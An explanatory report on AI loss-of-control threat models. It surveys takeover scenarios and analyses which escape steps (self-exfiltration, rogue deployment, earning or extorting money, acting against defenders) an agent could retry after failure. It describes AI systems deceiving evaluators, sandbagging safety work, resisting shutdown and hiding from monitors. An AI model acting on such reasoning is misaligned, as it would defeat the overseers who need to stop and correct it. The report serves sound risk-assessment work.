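# One-shot and repeatable steps in AI loss-of-control scenarios

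## The stages of a loss-of-control scenario

A loss-of-control scenario is an account of how people could lose the ability to stop, limit or correct an AI system. Researchers write these scenarios to work out what would have to happen and where somebody could notice or intervene. The system is usually an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps using tools such as a computer or a web browser. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent obtains one thing, such as money or the use of more computers, which helps it obtain another, until people can no longer get rid of it.

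An agent could repeat some of these steps after a failure. For example, if one online marketplace closed its account, it could try another. Other steps may allow only one attempt, because a failure would alert people who can shut the agent down. An AI that can keep trying has less need to plan ahead, so the number of single-attempt steps affects how well an AI would have to plan before it became dangerous.

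### What the terms mean

There is no agreed definition of loss of control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions in bills, policy reports and research papers, and finds that they differ on how capable the AI has to be and whether people could ever regain control. A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover an AI system that merely goes beyond the scope its operators intended. The Singapore Consensus, a joint statement of research priorities, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A usable middle definition is that people can no longer reliably stop, limit or correct an AI system, whether or not they might later regain control.

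In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) imagine a defence ministry that hands its supply chains to an AI logistics system. The system reroutes supplies according to its own threat assessments and gives its overseers explanations that satisfy them. After six months the ministry can hardly override it without disrupting operations. The same researchers describe an incident from December 2025, in which a coding agent at the cloud company AWS was given a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system. The resulting outage did damage but ended after 13 hours. Stix and colleagues grade events by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt, and the outage would probably rank as a "deviation", their lowest grade. The next grade is "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The highest is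 "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

Takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems hold power that people cannot win back. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes copies of a model that seize permanent control over their own activity and rewards, then defend it against humans, eliminating them if necessary.

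Self-exfiltration means that an AI copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's systems. For example, an agent working inside an AI company might find a valid password for an outside cloud account and upload its weights there. If an employee or a foreign spy uploaded them, it would be ordinary theft rather than self-exfiltration.

A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It can sit inside the developer's own data centre, for example as a few dozen copies of a model running on spare chips under a job name that looks like routine testing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the testing organisation METR examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would share. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity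 to start small rogue deployments. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these limits should not be assumed to apply to later models.

None of this requires anyone to intend harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability and separate from malicious use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) adopts a distinction from the 2025 edition of that report between passive loss of control, where people delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical, and active loss of control,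 where the AI system works against oversight. The defence ministry's trouble is largely passive, while the chains of steps below involve active loss of control.

Uuk and colleagues also rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting experiments exist but have serious limits. The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. Their two studies of autonomous replication, the ability closest to escape, had conflicting results.

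### Four published scenarios

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) divides a takeover into four phases. In the "pre-criticality" phase, researchers build an AI that depends on them but gets better at improving itself. In the "recursive self-improvement" phase, the AI does most of that work, and its abilities come to far exceed human ones. During "covert preparation", it develops "a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals" and hides its intentions so that nobody shuts it down. By the "overt implementation" phase, it no longer needs to hide.

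In Bostrom's scenario, planning comes before nearly everything else, and the planner is extraordinarily good. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for a reading group on the book, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought most useful for taking control. They include strategizing, hacking (to steal hardware and money), social manipulation (to win support and escape control) and economic productivity (to earn money to spend on the takeover). Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so the scenario offers little guidance about a mediocre planner. Grace also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Davis suggests that a supercomputer might stand to a human as an elephant stands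 to a mouse. If he is right, money, machines and helpers matter more than Bostrom's phases imply, and intelligence matters less.

In Cotra's story, a fictional company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, by rewarding it for good performance on a very wide range of tasks. In the lab, Alex behaves well as far as its evaluators can tell, but misleads them when this earns more reward. Magma then deploys many copies, with no sudden explosion in Alex's abilities beforehand. The copies advance science and technology so fast that people lose track of the details. The copies also amass power, and they launch a takeover attempt once they expect it to succeed. Cotra assumes from the start that Alex can make creative long-term plans, since Magma would try hard to teach it this skill. She also assumes that Magma takes only basic precautions, and she calls the exact story very unlikely.

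She does consider what would happen if people stopped an attempt in time. Magma would probably penalise the behaviour in further training, which would likely make Alex more patient and calculating and give researchers fewer warning signs. So a failed attempt need not end the risk, at least if the company retrains the model instead of switching it off for good.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centres on a failure of this sort. A fictional company, OpenBrain, relies on a model called Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. In September 2027 the company finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as though the model had been deliberately doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect a lot of activity related to AI takeover and deception, sometimes during unrelated work. A whistleblower leaks a memo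 on these findings in October. A joint committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. Agent-4 continues its work more cautiously and designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4, with "details to be figured out along the way". By December Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and trading favours among them.

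Bollinger and colleagues' "Power-Seeking Agent" threat model is the most recent of the four. An agent inside a major AI company recognises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks it gets more computing power through legitimate-looking requests, then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual computing use and try to isolate the system, several outside copies are already running. Finally, the agent pays for more computing with cryptocurrency it earns by automatically reporting software flaws to companies that offer rewards for them. It takes resources wherever it finds them and doesn't target particular victims.

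| Scenario | Stages in order | Place of planning | Does the AI leave the developer's systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Early AI; rapid self-improvement; secret preparation; open action | A full plan before action, by an AI far beyond humans | Only if it has to |
| Cotra, 2022 | Lab training; deployment; amassing power; takeover attempt | A skill from training; the AI waits until it expects to succeed | The company deploys it |
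| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Sabotage and discovery; permission to continue; loyal successor; influence in government | A fixed goal, with details left open | No |
| Bollinger and colleagues, 2026 | More computing power; weights copied out; outside copies; money | Some foresight, then opportunism | Yes, early on |

The four texts, from earliest to latest, shift from an AI with a master plan towards one that takes opportunities as they arise. Four texts are too few to show a trend in the field, and their purposes differ. Bollinger and colleagues were looking for traces that an investigator could detect, which favours scenarios with a busy and somewhat careless agent. They also acknowledge that there was no confirmed real incident to check their models against. Still, the later scenarios at least make it conceivable that an AI could make much progress without planning every step in advance.

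### Five steps

Five steps recur across these stories, though no single story dwells on all of them.

- Getting money. Bostrom's AI earns or steals it, and the power-seeking agent collects rewards for software flaws.
- Getting computing power and running copies. An AI model does nothing unless it runs on a machine, and more machines allow more copies to work at once. OpenBrain supplies these itself: 400,000 copies of Agent-5 run on its hardware.
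- Recruiting human helpers, who may or may not know what they are helping. Agent-5's admirers in government mostly believe they have found an excellent assistant.
- Leaving the developer's systems, by self-exfiltration or some other route.
- Acting against coordinated opposition, that is, against companies, governments and other defenders who share information and act together. Cotra's takeover attempt and Bostrom's overt phase both belong to this step.

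The order of the steps can vary. The power-seeking agent has computing power before it has money, whereas an agent that started outside any company might need money first to rent servers. An AI can also skip steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave out the escape on purpose because they think its costs to the AI, such as people eventually noticing, would outweigh the benefits. They admit they could be wrong, because the AI might find it too difficult to align a successor to itself, a company in a race might respond to an escape with hasty and ineffective fixes, and copies outside could move faster without waiting for human approval. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that an agent could leave its weights where they are and keep buying access to models from commercial providers, which it can currently do under a pseudonym. The logistics system in the defence ministry skips the steps of acquiring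 resources, since the ministry gave it everything it uses.

### Plans, attempts and the dispute between them

One of two broad ways to get through such a chain is internal planning, which means comparing possible courses of action before acting. A driver plans in this sense by using a map to choose between the motorway and the back roads before setting off. An AI might make the comparison in hidden computation or in written reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models of early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which gives a monitor something to read.

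Trial and error means acting in the world, seeing what happens and adjusting the next attempt. Someone with a ring of unlabelled keys can try them one by one in the door. This requires no understanding of locks, only patience and a lock that still works after the wrong keys have been tried. Most activity mixes the two approaches. The driver who meets roadworks turns round, and the person with the keys may start with those that look about the right size.

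The dispute concerns how far the keys can stand in for the map. Some people say that an AI which plans badly cannot take over. Bostrom and Cotra both give their AI a strong ability to plan, and METR's results lend the view some support. Where progress was cheap to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on problems that called for strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary, and covert preparation would seem to need all of these. (METR drew its conclusions about rogue deployments, not about takeover, and models have moved on since.)

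Others reply that many attempts can replace a plan. The power-seeking agent need not predict which software flaw will earn a reward, because it and its copies can send in reports in parallel until some company pays. METR's results also partly support this reply, because trial and error depends on being able to check easily which attempts worked and adjust. An AI that is poor at strategy but good at tasks with a clear result might do well at exactly the steps it can repeat.

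The rejoinder is that this works only where failure leaves another chance. If the first wrong key sets off an alarm, the rest of the ring is useless. Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027, but people could still "pull the plug", so it holds off and works through existing politics. Alex, too, strikes only when it expects to succeed. (Developers face the same difficulty from the other side, under the name of humanity's "first critical try".)

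Whether an AI gets another chance after a failure can depend as much on how people respond as on the step itself. When OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4, the committee's vote lets Agent-4 try again with more care. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project recounts that ending in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario with several closely matched companies.

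## What makes a step repeatable

Most steps fall between one-shot steps, which allow only a single attempt, and steps that can be repeated without limit. Where a step falls in that range depends largely on five conditions.

### Five conditions

Bollinger and colleagues' power-seeking agent, which earns rewards by reporting software flaws, comes close to meeting all five. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.)

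- There are many targets. If one company turns down a report, the agent can write to the next.
- The agent can afford to fail. Suppose a report costs $10 to produce and earns a reward 1% of the time. Each reward then costs $1,000 on average, so reporting pays only if the rewards are larger than that. The agent also needs savings to last through bad luck. With $200 it can send 20 reports, and its chance of earning anything is 18%.
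- The failures do not all share a cause. If companies ignore every report from an anonymous account, the thousandth report does no better than the first.
- Feedback improves the next try. Suppose each rejection teaches the agent enough to raise its chance by a twentieth, from 1% to 1.05% and so on. After 40 reports it has a 71% chance of at least one reward, compared with 33% if it learns nothing.
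- Defenders do not learn faster than the attacker. If each failure instead lets the other side lower the agent's chance by a twentieth, the separate chances (1%, 0.95%, 0.90% and so on) add up to only 20%. The chance of any success then stays below 19%, however often the agent tries.

An agent does not always need all five. The person with a ring of unlabelled keys has only one door to try and learns little from each wrong key, but can keep trying because they lose almost nothing with each wrong key, another key may still fit, and nobody is changing the lock.

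### One target or one chance

A step can be called "one-shot" because its target is unique, meaning nothing else would do in its place, or because failure is final, meaning it ends the attempts. Either can be true without the other.

| | A failure leaves further attempts | A failure ends the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Many targets | An agent sends flaw reports to many companies, which do not compare notes | An agent inside an AI company asks employees for a password, and security staff shut it down as soon as one of them reports it |
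| One target | An agent looks for a flaw in one particular program, using its own copy | An AI openly challenges governments and companies that have joined forces and can still switch it off |

Having only one target doesn't hinder an agent much if it can practise unseen, as it can with its own copy of a program. Many targets are little help if any one of them can alert the others.

Changes that the agent cannot undo are usually what make a step one-shot. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's working memory, which it can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which it can only sometimes roll back. The paper classes an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if compensating would take too many resources. For example, an agent can delete its own record of a failed request for a password, but it cannot make the employee who received the request forget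 it.

People can also move a step from one column to the other, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4 in the two endings of *AI 2027*.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then all of n attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

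1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 500 give 99%. An even chance takes 69 attempts.

The formula shows how many more attempts a less skilled agent needs. An agent whose attempts work only 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000 of them to reach the same 63%, or ten times as many. If each attempt takes little effort and carries little risk, an agent that is ten times worse at choosing attempts loses little except time.

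### When a failure can end the attempts

The picture changes if a failure carries some risk of ending everything. The stopping chance, written d, is the probability that a failed attempt rules out all further ones. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- it succeeds, with chance p;
- it fails and ends the attempts, with chance (1 − p)d;
- it fails harmlessly, with chance (1 − p)(1 − d), and the agent is back where it started.

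Let P be the chance that the agent eventually succeeds, given unlimited targets. It either succeeds now or fails harmlessly and faces the same chance P again, so

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Harmless failures only delay the outcome. What matters is how likely success is compared with a failure that ends the attempts.

| Stopping chance d | Eventual success if p = 1% | Average number of attempts if p = 1% | Eventual success if p = 10% |
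|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 92% |
| 10% | 9% | 9 | 53% |
| 100% | 1% | 1 | 10% |

Repeatability is a matter of degree, and it depends on the agent as well as the step. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of being stopped, an agent that succeeds one time in ten will very likely succeed before it is stopped, but an agent that succeeds one time in a hundred has only about an even chance.

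An agent in a poor position can improve the quality of its attempts or make its failures less noticeable. Starting from p = 1% and d = 10%, raising p to 10% increases the eventual chance from 9% to 53%, while cutting d to 0.1% instead increases it to 91%. In the bottom row, the eventual chance equals p, so success depends entirely on the quality of the attempt.

The formula treats p and d as fixed, so it overstates the attacker's chances if defenders become more watchful after every failure. It also covers only one step. If a chain needs several steps to succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step.

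### When failures share a cause

Both formulas also assume that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the method can't work at all, perhaps because defenders have already fixed the flaw it relies on, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, and 500 independent attempts at 1% would give a 99% chance of at least one success. Here the chance is just under 50%, because 500 attempts are almost certain to produce a success only if the method can work.

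Most of that 50% comes from the first 100 attempts, which give 43%. After 100 failures in a row, the chance that the method can work at all drops from 50% to about 12%. The agent would then probably do better to look for a different method.

The result changes if the two halves are targets instead of possible worlds. If half of all companies still have the flaw and each attempt goes to a new company picked at random, 500 attempts again give a 99% chance of success. If the agent makes all 500 attempts on one company, the chance falls back to 50%. Attempts spread across many targets are therefore more likely to produce a success than the same number of attempts on one target, even when no failure is final.

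*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states the general rule for security testing. Treating every task in a set as if it had the average difficulty overstates how many of the tasks repeated attempts will solve.

Assuming that attempts are independent can greatly overstate how much repetition helps. In *CurveShift* (2026), an older generation of models solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt. Ten attempts raised this only to 7.0%, while a simulation with independent attempts predicted 19.6%. Newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt, so ten attempts by the older models closed little of the gap between generations.

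### Repeated attempts by language models

Researchers have two standard measures for repeated attempts at a task: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains how to estimate both from more than k runs. If c out of m runs succeeded, pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. For example, with three successes in ten runs, pass@2 is 53% and pass^2 is 7%.

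For an attacker who can retry a step, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Some tests of whether models can copy themselves to new machines also use it. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, better fits an agent that has to avoid notice every day, or defenders who have to stop every attempt. Defenders who stop 99% of attempts have only a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row.

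Safety testers need to run each task repeatedly because a single run can easily miss damage that an agent does only some of the time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measured the damage that agents from six model families did through irreversible actions, such as unwanted changes to a database. Agents from every family did some damage, but no task led to damage on every run.

In early work, retries greatly raised success rates on some tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of real faults in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price. On competition mathematics, retries raised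 the success rate of the tiny model Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57%. But no Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems, even in 10,000 attempts.

On a single problem with a fixed p, the chance of having no success yet should fall exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with every attempt. In these results, the average over many problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, shrinking by the same factor with every *doubling* of the attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to differences in difficulty between problems. The chance does fall exponentially on each problem, but a few problems have such a small p that they stay unsolved after a great many attempts, and these come to dominate the average.

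Suppose the success chances of different problems are evenly spread between 0 and 100%. The share still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem had a 50% chance instead, the first attempt would still succeed half the time, but fewer than one in a thousand problems would remain unsolved after ten attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. With repeated jailbreak attempts, the average failure rate against one model, Llama 3 8B, fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average. An attacker that can use any target can choose the easy ones, so the hard problems in the tail matter only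 if it needs one of them in particular.

More recent systems show the same diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, reported that ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems in one attempt and 49% within 16. The first doubling of attempts added about 7 percentage points and the fourth added 4. Newer models have since exceeded these scores. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and sets no limit on what the model could do after more training.

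Four studies from 2026 used longer tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or giving an employee access to an application. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous request. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also had agents build on their own code, over 69 long tasks. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

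| Test | Model | One attempt | At least one success | All attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 79% | 48% |
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 71% | 47% |
| Business tasks, 20 attempts | Kimi K3 | 57% | 94% | 18% |
| Chains of 20 requests, 8 attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 84% | – |
| Long coding tasks, 4 attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 32% | – |
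| Reverse engineering, 4 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 99% | 73% |

A model's score on single attempts is a poor guide to which steps it could get through by trying repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi K3 do about equally well on the business tasks with a single attempt. Given 20 attempts, Kimi K3 solves nearly every task, while GPT-6 Astra still fails all 20 on 147 of the 507 tasks. So the two would be roughly equal on a one-shot step, but Kimi K3 would be far better on a repeatable one.

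If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 58% success rate per attempt would make at least one success in 20 attempts practically certain. GPT-6 Astra reached only 71% because it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on most of these tasks. This pattern varies with both the task and the model. On reverse engineering, GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts on only two of 262 problems.

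Switching models may not help much with the hardest tasks. Cuadron and Gupta found that on the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 16% of chains and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in either group. If an attacker ran several different models, many of their failures would probably be correlated.

### Learning from a failed attempt

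Most of these tests start every attempt from scratch. The evidence is surprisingly mixed on whether an agent does better when it can see what went wrong last time.

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small models, giving them up to six attempts at tasks such as finding and buying a product in an online shop. In one condition, the model tried again with no memory of earlier attempts. In another, it wrote a reflection on each failure and read its reflections before the next attempt. On the shopping tasks, reflection raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 nano from 39% to 55% but lowered that of GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50% to 46%. A wrong diagnosis can keep the agent on a bad approach that a fresh attempt might have avoided by luck. For all three models, a method that asked the model to divide its remaining attempts among several approaches did better than retrying without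 memory.

Agents also seem to keep using plans that have failed. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a puzzle about unscrewing bolts wrote 24 summaries for their next attempt. In all 24, they blamed execution or observation, such as a missing screenshot. Fifteen summaries included instructions to continue with the failed plan, and none included a different plan.

Training can improve a model's ability to learn from a failed attempt. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an untrained model that had failed to fix a software fault succeeded on a second attempt 11.6% of the time if it saw its earlier failure and 13.7% if it started afresh. After training designed to make use of failures, the model succeeded 19.0% of the time with that information and 17.0% without it. The advantage from seeing the failure is small, but it shows that the feedback condition depends partly on how developers train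 the agent.

Trial and error takes a little planning, because an agent that has failed has to work out whether to repeat the attempt, change a detail or abandon the method. Models of 2026 often got this wrong. The simplest way to retry is to make fresh attempts with no memory of earlier ones. This avoids the problem, but it works only where failures have minor consequences.

### Who checks the result

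Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the attempts is accepted by a grader that knows the right answer. An agent acting in the world has no such grader, but it can tell whether some steps worked, such as whether a password opened an account or a payment arrived. Other steps give no clear signal. The agent may be unable to tell whether a human helper has gone to the police, or whether defenders have noticed it and are waiting.

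Extra attempts can be almost useless without a good way to check them. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts per mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 83% to 98%. But the model had to submit a single answer. When the researchers chose that answer by majority vote or with a separate scoring model, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

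*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a ceiling for an agent that keeps trying until an imperfect checker accepts an answer. Let T be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. However many attempts the agent makes, its final answer is correct with chance

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If T is 100%, this is the same formula as before with F in place of d. Accepting a wrong answer ends the search just as a shutdown would, except that the agent believes it has succeeded.

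Repeating the check doesn't necessarily help either, because the checker's failures can also be correlated. In one of the paper's examples, p is 40%, T is 90% and F is 47%, which gives a ceiling of 56%. Running the checker many times and taking the majority verdict lowers the ceiling to 50%, because it accepts 60% of the wrong answers most of the time.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming problems until their code passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Weaker models more often produced code that passed the basic tests but was wrong, so some could not match one attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited retries. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. If the penalty for a wrong answer was larger than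 the reward for a right one, the best number could be zero.

Current models are poor at checking some kinds of work. Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether finished code was correct, and they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% when agents received one outside notice after each failed request that verification had failed, with no other details, and one chance to repair the work.

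Benchmarks also undo the agent's changes after each attempt. Li and colleagues reset the database every time so that one run could not affect another. In 81% of failed runs, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then finished as though nothing was wrong, and 43% of failed runs left changes that nobody had asked for. In a real company, these changes would remain for the next attempt. They might get in the agent's way, and somebody might notice them.

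Tests of hacking ability leave out how defenders react, which matters most for the stopping chance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack small simulated company networks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. But the networks have no active defenders, and AISI does not penalise a model for setting off alerts. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that models have outgrown such settings and that realistic tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that these tests would cost much more and that results would depend on the defenders' skill.

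The response to failed attempts could considerably change an attack's overall chance of success. If an attack works three times in ten and nobody reacts to failures, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. If each failure instead has a 50% chance of getting the agent permanently locked out, the chance of success is 46%, even with no limit on attempts.

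## Getting money

An AI outside human control would need money mainly to buy computing power. It could earn the money or steal it, and would have millions of possible customers or victims. Few of them would share information with each other, so this step looks well suited to trial and error. So far, AI agents left to run businesses have mostly lost money, while criminals directing AI agents have broken into dozens of organisations.

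### One attempt

The flaw reports that Bollinger and colleagues' power-seeking agent sends to companies are an example of an honest attempt to get money. The agent needs a copy of the program, computing time to search it for flaws, an account with a company that pays rewards, and somewhere to receive the payment. If the company rejects a report, it learns only that this account sent in a poor one, and companies that offer rewards get plenty of those. An accepted report gives the agent money, a payment record and an account in better standing. Collecting the payment is probably the most awkward step, if the company asks who is behind the account.

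Extortion requires a way into the victim's network, an anonymous address and a cryptocurrency wallet. A failed break-in can alert the victim's security staff, who may share what they learn about the agent's tools. If the agent rents a model from a commercial provider, the provider may also notice. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An agent running on its own copied weights would not face this risk. Successful extortion also exposes the agent, because the victim knows about the crime and police can try to trace the payment.

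### Honest earning

In the most direct test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as possible in four days, with internet access and $5,000. It made $0 in four runs, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and global risks.

Four runs can't show that the chance of success was zero. An agent with a 16% chance of earning something in each run would still earn nothing in all four about half the time. Stronger models have also come out since. But the agent was free to try many small ideas in four days, which suits trial and error fairly well, so the result is some evidence against the view that money is easy to get.

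Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, has run longer experiments. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the company worked on a vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the AI into giving away all its stock. Andon Labs then put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to the podcast episode *World's first AI store manager*, Luna started with $100,000 and used it to sign a lease, bargain with suppliers and hire staff.

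Luna's mistakes have been expensive and rather ordinary. 80,000 Hours reported that it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and that its scheduling errors closed the shop for three days. In August 2026 it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had by then forgotten the attendance policy it had written. The shop was still losing money in September, although Schäfer found in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the employees were content.

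A café in Stockholm run by an AI called Mona has done no better. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI model costs at least as much as the café takes in, leaving nothing for rent, wages or coffee.

These businesses are a hard test for an agent that relies on repeated attempts. A shop has a lease, a payroll and one location, and it may take weeks to learn whether a decision was good. METR found that agents do worse where feedback is poor. An AI that needs money could instead sell small pieces of work online, where each attempt costs little.

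There is some evidence that people will pay for such work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used its model Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without it. Employers were therefore already paying salaries for work that depended heavily on an AI, as long as a person supplied a name and appeared as the employee. People also earn money by reporting software flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions an intruder who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies, both of which the intruder had also extorted.

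In both cases, the Opus test may have lacked a person to decide what work to do. The North Korean workers chose the jobs and the employer then told them what to do, while Opus 4.7 had to find something worth doing itself.

### Why low success rates can pay

Cormac Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) divides online attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs less than twice as much. In a targeted attack, such as studying a company director before writing to them, each extra target costs as much as the last. Revenue in both cases is the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who fall for the attack and the average amount taken from each victim.

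One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. At the US minimum wage, the same money would pay for an hour of an attacker's time on each of 386 targets.

Writing better messages does not close this gap. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. That is 4.5 times as many, but the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people. Personalised spam would be profitable only if personalising each message cost no more than a few thousandths of a cent, which in 2010 meant automating it completely.

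The targeted attacker therefore needs richer victims. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people, but each of the targeted attacker's victims is worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attacker comes out ahead with a success rate a little over ten times the spammer's. This rules out nearly everybody, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank account that anyone can get into if they know the name of the owner's dog. Finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the money in the few accounts those names would open.

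AI agents weaken this limit because they can do the research themselves. If an agent could study a target for 10 cents (an invented figure), $2,800 would cover 28,000 people instead of 386. That is still a tiny fraction of the number spam reaches, so the agent would have to earn more per person than spam does. But many targets that were not worth an hour of a criminal's time would become worth attacking.

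A second paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), examines how many failures an attacker can afford. It defines a viable target as one that would bring in money if attacked. If 1% of targets are viable and the attacker cannot tell which, each success has to bring a net gain of 99 times the cost of an attempt for the attacker to break even.

If attempts cost almost nothing, an attacker can profit at almost any success rate. Otherwise, an attacker who would lose money by attacking everyone has to be selective, and will miss some viable targets as a result. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker is fairly good at guessing who is viable. When the share of viable targets falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the number of victims falls 24-fold. At still lower shares, a tenfold fall can cut the number of victims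 a thousandfold. Better guessing would help, but the attacker can only learn to guess well by finding many victims first.

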